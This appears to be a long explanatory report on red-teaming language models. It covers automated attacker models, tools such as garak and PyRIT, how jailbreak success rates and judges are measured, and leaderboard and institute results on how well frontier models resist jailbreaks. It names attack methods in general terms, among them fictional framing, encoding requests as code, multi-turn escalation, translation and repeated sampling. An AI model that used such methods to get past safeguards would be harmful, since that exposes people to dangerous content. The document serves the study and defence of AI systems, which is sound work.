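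| A video-processing application | Uploaded a specially made video file | An outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal resources |

A team that tried only jailbreaks would have missed most of these problems, because only the first two cases depend on getting past a model's restrictions. In the third and fourth, the team imitated people with no bad intentions. The fifth is a familiar kind of software flaw, which Microsoft fixed with standard measures, updating the component and isolating it from the network.

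The cases illustrate the range of the work but don't show how common each problem is. Microsoft chose which cases to publish and did not report how many of the 100 products had each type of weakness.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against confusing red-teaming with benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of questions on many models. A benchmark makes models easy to compare but covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Microsoft's test of the automated scam, for example, explored a harm that existing benchmarks did not measure well. NVIDIA adds that developers can train a model on a public benchmark or block its exact prompts, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model is secure, although a bad score does reveal weaknesses.

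Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. One exercise before a launch is therefore not enough, and they recommend repeating rounds of attack and repair until an attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker. Microsoft used repeated rounds on its Phi-3 models.

### How people attack models by hand

People improvised attacks on language models before there were formal procedures. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The interviewers first approached those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Some attacked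 models professionally, but most did so in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about what the models might do.

The participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred terms such as "alchemy". The researchers settled on "LLM red teaming" and identified five defining features:

- It is limit-seeking, because people look for the boundaries of what a model will do.
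- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual.
- It is a team effort, in that people borrow and build on each other's prompts even when they don't belong to a formal team.
- It requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to try things without knowing why they work.

The researchers also sorted 35 techniques into 12 strategies, and the strategies into five categories: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalising and stratagems. They expected the techniques to become outdated sooner than the strategies. Some participants had already seen developers block methods from one week to the next.

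This describes a community at an unusual moment well, but it works less well as a general definition of red-teaming. The researchers recruited people who shared their attacks openly, so the participants predictably cooperated and described their intentions as harmless. The researchers also chose to study manual attacks.

The interviews show why a manual like OWASP's could be useful. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most had no organised way of recording their prompts and results, and many thought they should have one. A developer who received a screenshot from such a session might struggle to reproduce the problem.

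### Automated red-teaming

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so developers also use models to attack other models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker can then use the score to write a better prompt, and the process repeats.

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI developer DeepMind. The attacker was also Gopher, given a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions to ask someone. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that they had trained to recognise offensive replies, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

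The attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them led to replies that the judge considered offensive, a total of 18,444 failures. No person had written a single one of the questions. The researchers then tried to raise the rate by showing the attacker its earlier successes as examples, by training it on them, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the attacker earned a reward for each question:

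reward = −log(1 − r)

Here r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and about 4.6 when r is 0.99, so the attacker gains most from replies that the judge is nearly certain about. An attacker trained only on this reward might find one good question and repeat it forever. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drift, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and training made this total as small as possible:

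α × drift + (1 − α) × attack loss

The attack loss falls as the expected reward rises, and α sets the balance between variety and success. With α at 0.3, the lowest value tested, more than 40% of the questions led to offensive replies. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it drew offensive replies. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human attackers.

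The 40% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the chatbot would offend a real user. It mostly reflects one weakness that the attacker found and exploited repeatedly. The list of different weaknesses is more useful to developers than the percentage.

The same method uncovered other problems. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot copied at least 13 consecutive words from its training text. When the attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 replies contained one. Some were real helpline numbers given in the wrong context, and at least one belonged to a private person.

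Developers now have ready-made tools for red-teaming. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 of them, including Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, and garak and PyRIT are still updated regularly.

Garak scans language models for vulnerabilities. Its "probes" send prompts to a model, and its "detectors" examine the replies. The paper that describes it, *garak* (2024), compares it to Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending out data and analysing what comes back. NVIDIA stores attacks that have worked on one model and uses garak to try them on others. The tool can produce a report covering more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

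PyRIT lets testers combine collections of prompts, converters that rewrite them, attack strategies that span several messages, and scorers that evaluate the replies. The attacker can be a powerful model without the usual restrictions. Microsoft's *PyRIT* documentation also describes ready-made scenarios for repeated testing and a graphical interface for people who want to take part themselves.

Neither tool runs an exercise on its own. In Walton (2026, *LLMHaxor Update*), a professional tester reports that such tools have become much easier to connect to a client's application over the past year. But testers still have to keep the connection logged in and format each message correctly, or they may test a different layer from the one they intended. For instance, if the furniture shop pointed a scanner straight at the underlying model, the scan could not find the fault in the lookup tool.

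### What people and programs each miss

Programs can run more attacks than people can. PyRIT, for example, can repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works. Programs also try attacks that a person trying to be provocative wouldn't think of. In the human-written set that Perez and colleagues used for comparison, 36% of the questions were offensive, against 2.3% of the questions from the attacker's first, untrained version. The program was therefore much more likely to reveal that an inoffensive question could get an offensive reply. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-written dataset.

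That comparison is from 2022, and the target model had a prompt rather than safety training to keep it polite. The comparison is good evidence that people overlook some failures, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many they would overlook in a current model.

People are better than programs at noticing problems that nobody has told them to look for. A program needs a judge with some idea of what counts as harmful, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed judge can miss whole types of failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and chemical weapons, where the team called in experts. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, judges will need to know more to recognise a dangerous answer.

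Some judgements depend on culture or emotion. A reply may be harmless in one country and inflammatory in another, and a chatbot's answer to a grieving user may seem cold to a person even though it breaks no rule. NVIDIA adds that experienced attackers can sense when a model is close to complying and keep pressing, or anticipate a refusal and try a different approach. An attacker model can adapt too, but only to signals its judge measures.

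People also connect weaknesses in different parts of a system. A program could have asked the shop's chatbot about thousands of orders, but a person had to suspect that the lookup tool had no check and realise what the sequential numbering would allow.

The two approaches work best together. A person finds a new kind of failure, a program generates hundreds of variations to test how far the failure extends, and people review the results where the judge's verdict is uncertain. OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 roughly followed this pattern.

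### The strain on testers

Testers who look for harmful replies may spend days imitating abusers or reading detailed descriptions of violence and self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm and make testers less productive, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. Companies have a reason to give these testers the material most likely to hurt them, because they may be good at recognising abuse aimed at people like themselves.

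OpenAI recommends informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support for testers. Microsoft's team also wants testers to be able to step away when they need to. These precautions are sensible, but neither company gives figures on how many testers suffer harm or how well the precautions work.

Automation can spare people some of this reading, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, because a program can discard the harmless replies and score the obvious failures. The remaining work may be more intense, however. If the program forwards only the replies that seem most harmful or hardest to classify, testers will read fewer replies in a day, but a larger share of them will be disturbing.

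## How is the success of an attack measured?

Testers usually report the attack success rate. If S is 1 for an attempt that the judge counts as successful and 0 for one that it doesn't, the rate over N attempts is

attack success rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) ÷ N

The furniture shop's team got the address in 6 of 20 attempts, so its attack success rate was 30%. But all 20 attempts had the same goal, so someone who counted goals instead of attempts would report 100%.

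Most published success rates count how many forbidden requests an attack gets a model to fulfil, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers try each request on a list, often many times, and may record a success if any one reply is judged to fulfil it.

The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, only one would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, but an answer to any of them raised the success rate.

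### Repeated tries

Suppose that each try has the same chance of success, p, and that the tries are independent. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of success per try, is 2% and the attacker makes 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A developer could report 2% and a critic 87% for the same attack on the same model, and both would be right. If account monitoring stopped the attacker after ten tries, the chance of at least one success would be about 18%.

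Researchers have sometimes compared success rates based on different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper that reported 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. The first figure was based on 392 replies to each request, and the second on one. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

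They also tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They sent each of the 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, unchanged, with a high temperature (the setting that controls how much replies vary). For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Anyone who presents a new jailbreak should therefore show that it works better than repeating the same request.

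The formula is less reliable for a list of requests, because some are harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance per try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries the attacker succeeds on only about 49% of the requests, not the 87% given by the formula. The formula also doesn't fit an attacker who learns from each refusal, because later tries are more likely to succeed.

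The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction with one that keeps rewording them. The fiction attack scored 32% with one reply per request, and the rewording attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both could have at most five replies, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The rewording attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, which may explain part of the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of tries, which would let readers compare attacks that had the same number.

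### Errors by the judge

Reading thousands of replies takes a lot of work, so researchers usually have a program judge them. Even a fairly accurate program can badly misestimate the success rate when few attacks actually succeed.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which 1% are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but also flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Replies | Flagged by the judge |
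|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

The judge reports a success rate of about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of its flags are false. In general,

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A tester who knew both of the judge's error rates could calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Here, that gives 1%. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can change the answer a lot. If the tester believed it was 4% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give about 2.2%.

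Repeated tries make false alarms worse, because each harmless reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would wrongly record a success for about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

A comparison between models can be unfair even when the same judge scores all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each produce harmful replies half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge could still report 46% for one model and 60% for the other if its errors are mostly missed harmful replies for the first and mostly false alarms for the second. Similarly, in practice, researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from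 Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models.

Judges can also undercount jailbreaks. *ADVERSA* (2026) warns that a judge model's own safety training may make it score too cautiously. Its experiment uses a panel of judges and hides their scores from the attacker model. Hiding the scores is sensible because an attacker that can see them may learn to mislead the judges instead of getting harmful answers.

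### Replies that comply but do not help

The simplest judge searches a reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It can therefore count nonsense as a successful jailbreak.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem. An earlier paper had reported that just translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4, and had printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full replies were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing that would help someone make an explosive.

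They responded with a new test, StrongREJECT, which has 313 forbidden requests and a program for scoring the replies. They chose requests that leading models refused and that had answers a person could check. The scoring program asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal, and how specific and convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. It converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

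score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. If a reply is rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, those ratings convert to 0.75 and 0.25, and the reply scores their average, 0.5.

To check the scores, Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 higher. The phrase search also ranked jailbreaks poorly, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one.

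Jailbreaks often make models less competent. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin already answered without a jailbreak, any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers. The exceptions, notably attacks in which another model wrote or refined the prompts, should worry developers most.

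Judges still score translation attacks inconsistently. In 2026 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages. A phrase search counted 96% of the attempts as successful, while a model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. When they read one model's replies to 50 requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

StrongREJECT's method has limits too. Its judge may miss errors in a reply that is specific and convincing. The method also suits requests for instructions better than requests for abusive text, which does harm without anyone acting on it.

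*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,642 replies that one version of StrongREJECT's scoring program had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other automatic judges did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

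The "coin flip" of the title applies to difficult cases. The researchers had left out every reply that the first judge labelled safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But borderline replies are common when an attack makes thousands of tries and keeps the replies the judge scores highest. One such attack, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, appeared to be the most successful in one comparison but came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

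The human raters judged whether the model had complied, not whether its information was correct. If they had also rejected answers that wouldn't work, even fewer of the flagged replies would have counted as harmful.

### Comparing attacks, defences and judges

The survey by Xu and colleagues, published in May 2026, included experiments meant to make results easier to compare. Of the 28 earlier surveys and test collections they reviewed, 20 measured attacks only by success rate. Xu and colleagues also measured how consistent attacks were, how well they transferred between models, and how much they cost. They ran 13 attacks on ten models using 200 harmful goals, with more than 48,000 attempts in total. Two automatic judges assessed the replies, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed.

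The table compares five of the attacks. It lists how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each attack used on one small model, Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | General method | Average success | Lowest and highest by model | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Disguises the request as a different task | 67% | 0% to 91% | 5,682 | 48 |
| ActorBreaker | Leads up to the request over a conversation | 61% | 25% to 80% | 81,789 | 336 |
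| LLM-Adaptive | Uses the model's word probabilities to search for a prompt | 58% | 0% to 99% | 444,005 | 668 |
| CodeAttacker | Puts the request into computer code | 55% | 28% to 80% | 889 | 15 |
| Best-of-N | Makes small random changes and tries again | 18% | 4% to 43% | 28,781 | 127 |

LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker had about the same average success rate, but LLM-Adaptive used about 500 times as many tokens. It also nearly always worked on some models and hardly ever worked on others, so a developer whose model is in either group would learn little from its 58% average. The ten models were released between 2023 and 2025, so we can learn more from the results about the attacks than about the safety of current models.

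Xu and colleagues measured consistency by making ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculating the standard deviation of the results. LLM-Adaptive had the lowest average, 0.03, and ReNeLLM the highest, 0.44. A low standard deviation indicates a reliable attack only if the success rate is also high, because the standard deviation is zero both when an attack always works and when it always fails.

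They measured a defence by how much it reduced the success rate:

defence success rate = (rate without the defence − rate with it) ÷ rate without it

The best of the five defences checked the model's internal values for signs of an attack before the model replied. On both models tested, it stopped at least 96% of previously successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks. It was much weaker against the other two, ActorBreaker and an attack that used several languages. A safety reminder in the system prompt stopped 94% of previously successful attempts by one persuasion attack on a Llama model but only 1% on a Mistral model. A defence that rewrote the model's replies was slow and sometimes spoiled correct answers to harmless questions.

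These attacks were not designed to beat the defences. Xu and colleagues say researchers still need to test the defences based on internal values against attackers who know how these defences work.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether newer models resisted attacks well only because their developers had trained them on the same public list of goals. They trained two older models on the list, which cut the average attack success rate by about 28 percentage points. The rate also fell by about 26 points on a new set of goals, so the models had learned something more general than the list. The older models were still easier to attack than the best newer ones.

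For judges, the results were more encouraging than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where a version of LlamaGuard was among the judges that did little better than chance. On 300 examples labelled by three experts, a judge made up of several AI agents gave an overall success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the rate from the experts' labels. LlamaGuard, a much cheaper judge, was off by about eight points.

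The difference in test material probably explains much of this gap. A judge can do well on a general collection of replies and badly on the borderline ones that a particular attack produces. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each attack and each model they compare.

### Severity and wrongful refusals

A success rate counts a slightly improper answer the same as a working weapon. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI grades severity in cybersecurity. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, so it has an interest in promoting its method, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

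Scale's graders score the request before they read the reply, because the reply could change how malicious the request seems. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, someone who receives an explanation of an attack must still write the program and find a target, while someone who receives a working program only has to find a target.

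The two scores together give a severity of critical, high or medium. For example, a working scanner for security flaws is rated medium if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a victim. Graders assess the conversation as a whole, because an attacker can collect a dangerous program in harmless-looking pieces. They also ignore cover stories, such as a user's claim to be a penetration tester.

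Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Most people who ask AI models for help with security are developers, students or defenders, and they need many of the same tools as attackers. If testers measured only harmful answers, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Scale Labs has studied wrongful refusals using 2,390 real interactions from a student network-defense competition.

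In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 prompts written by people. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attacking a system and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model (a leading model whose developer keeps the parameters private) stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

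Those differences are too large to come from small errors by the judge. The lowest scores also imply that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of the harmless replies from the best two models. The scores can't be used to determine how many harmful replies it missed, or whether it raised more false alarms about a model that refuses less often. Scale did not name the models, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

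Each prompt in this test was a single message. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, and having experts judge what it builds. A model that scored under 1% here could do worse on that kind of test.

### The attacker's cost and time

Another measure is the attacker's average cost per success. If each independent try costs c and succeeds with probability p, this average is c ÷ p. An attack that costs one cent per try and works 2% of the time costs 50 cents per success, while one that costs $5 per try and works half the time costs $10. The first attack is 20 times cheaper per success, despite its much lower success rate.

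This calculation leaves out the effort of recognising a success. If only one of 50 recipes works, the attacker may need expertise to find it, and testing them could be dangerous. The attacker has the same problem as the researcher's judge. Checking is easy for some goals, such as writing a program to open a locked account, because the attacker can run the program and see whether the account opens.

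Expert hours are a useful measure when people search for jailbreaks by hand, as in the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newest classifiers. A developer can use the number of hours to estimate whether an attack would be worth the effort. But a specialist with good software can do more in an hour than a beginner, so a report should state who the attackers were, what access they had and what they already knew.

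Finding a jailbreak can also take far more or less time than using it. Anthropic separates the two in its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. Reviewers score how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack. They also score how much the jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, and how many tasks it works on.

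A jailbreak's severity on this scale can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score 0, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Its success rate would be the same in both cases.

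### What a failed search shows

Sometimes testers try an attack many times and never succeed. This doesn't prove that the success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

If 300 attempts at an attack all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. But if the rate were 1%, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

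If the judge catches only 90% of harmful replies, 300 unflagged replies count as only about 270 correctly judged failures, and the limit rises to about 1.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are a random sample of the attacks the tester cares about, but a real attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose only one in a million prompts of some kind gets past a model's restrictions. A random test of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly find none that work, but an attacker who worked one out from earlier replies, or read about one on a forum, could use it every time.

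A search by skilled people who adapt to each refusal is better evidence of how a model would hold up against such an attacker, but no similar formula converts the hours they spent into a limit on what another person could do. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which one good example shows that a model can behave badly. A failed search doesn't prove that the model can't, so testers who find nothing should report who searched, for how long, and with what access.

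## How well do current models resist red-team attacks?

Current models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In the summer of 2026, testers tried the same 1,500 attacks on models from four leading companies. Two of the models resisted every attack, at least by the testers' definition of success, while more than 200 attacks succeeded against each of the other two. But attackers who adapt to a model's replies can do better than any fixed list of attacks, and they have jailbroken models that resisted this list.

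### The AI Security Leaderboard

The comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in Berkeley, California, which launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. As Timm, Struppek and colleagues explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers first broke known jailbreaks into 67 components. They took most of the ideas from research papers, code collections and online forums, but rewrote them because companies often block the exact wording of well-known prompts. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

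The testers reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so they had to get past any filters as well as the models' safety training. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the rest were simpler, with an obviously harmful purpose.

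Running every attack with every request on four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.

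| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

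The cost is an estimate of what an attacker would spend, on average, trying random combinations until finding a universal one. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than as a price.

It also assumes an attacker with no skill. Of the red-teamer's 500 choices, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to either model, so an attacker who did might find more.

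FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims more than these results support. It says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every area tested. But an attack needed to work in only one area to count as universal, and the expert-chosen attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which introduces a July 2026 interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also treats biology as the exception for both Grok and Gemini.

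### What it means that two models "held"

FAR.AI says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" because none of the 1,500 attacks reached the 75% mark in any area. The two models may still have answered some requests, since an attack that got answers to half of the requests about explosives would not have reached that mark.

After 1,000 failures, the rule for failed searches gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such random combinations are universal jailbreaks. Up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could therefore still work. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a lower limit for a similar reason, and the true cost could be far higher.

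The judge was also more likely to miss a successful attack than to count a failed one as a success. It consisted of three automatic scorers, which checked whether a reply complied, answered the original request and contained enough of the expected harmful details. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies and found that it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed that share of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal. Nobody checked whether the harmful replies were accurate.

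The testers' most important omission was attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which would have cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard also covers only text replies, so it doesn't show how the models behave as agents.

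OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much this gap can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in the week of 29 June. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (May 2026) reports that the UK institute's experts had already found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI gave them, even when the model was acting as an agent. OpenAI can change the safeguards around a model without renaming it, so the two teams may have faced different defences. The institute's experts could also keep changing their approach, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed.

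*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found a similar pattern across hundreds of thousands of automated attempts based on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed. Most of the successes came from programs that repeatedly revised their attacks. Another version of the study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), also covers Fable 5.1 and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either.

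FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers reported in June. A test at launch might therefore have had a different result.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

On 11 May 2026 FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe sending the model harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They report that it refused every request they made plainly. They then tried three attacks that needed no advanced knowledge of machine learning.

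| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An existing public jailbreak | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A second attack | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A third attack | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in each area. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas Souly and colleagues found that many older jailbreaks made models less capable.

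The first attack is the most damaging evidence. Someone had written it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model. Testing the new model against public jailbreaks would have revealed the problem before release.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could add filters that downloaded copies would lack. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

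A developer who relied on older public tests could easily have missed how weak DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. In July 2026, the cloud company Ubicloud gave the model 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to two well-known types of jailbreak from the research literature, compared with 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The 6.5-point gap understates the model's weakness, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and a suitable one was already public.

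### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures resistance by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads this work, defined the term in his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Under his definition, a universal jailbreak must consistently extract accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a complicated task would require, so eliciting a single toxic reply doesn't qualify.

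By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, compares biological misuse tests on two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

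That is a roughly 40-fold increase in effort, but it comes from one pair of systems in the area where companies have worked hardest, so it doesn't mean that models in general became 40 times harder to jailbreak in six months. Once the expert had finished, the new attack worked about as well as the old one. The extra hours might deter an amateur or give the company time to notice the attempts, but they would matter less to a determined specialist.

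Progress in other areas was much slower. Davies reported that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

These figures are now a year old. The institute has published a lot of red-team research in 2026, but its list of publications up to 23 November includes no newer comparison of attack times. However, the GPT-5.5 result shows that the institute's experts could still find universal jailbreaks in a leading model in 2026.

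### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, where they choose both the tests and the details to release.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same underlying model, except that Fable has additional classifiers around it. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether it found less serious ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

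A model can therefore get slightly worse at refusing while the product built on it still resists serious attacks. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service also improved Mythos 5.1's replies, but a business using the model without them would not get this benefit.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra. On the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

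Sol failed to refuse 41% of these requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI presents its result as evidence of better training in the model itself, so its test may have left out the surrounding classifiers that FAR.AI's attacks had to pass. OpenAI may also have filled the test with attacks that had already worked on earlier models. In either case, the 41% isn't an estimate of how often customers can jailbreak the finished product.

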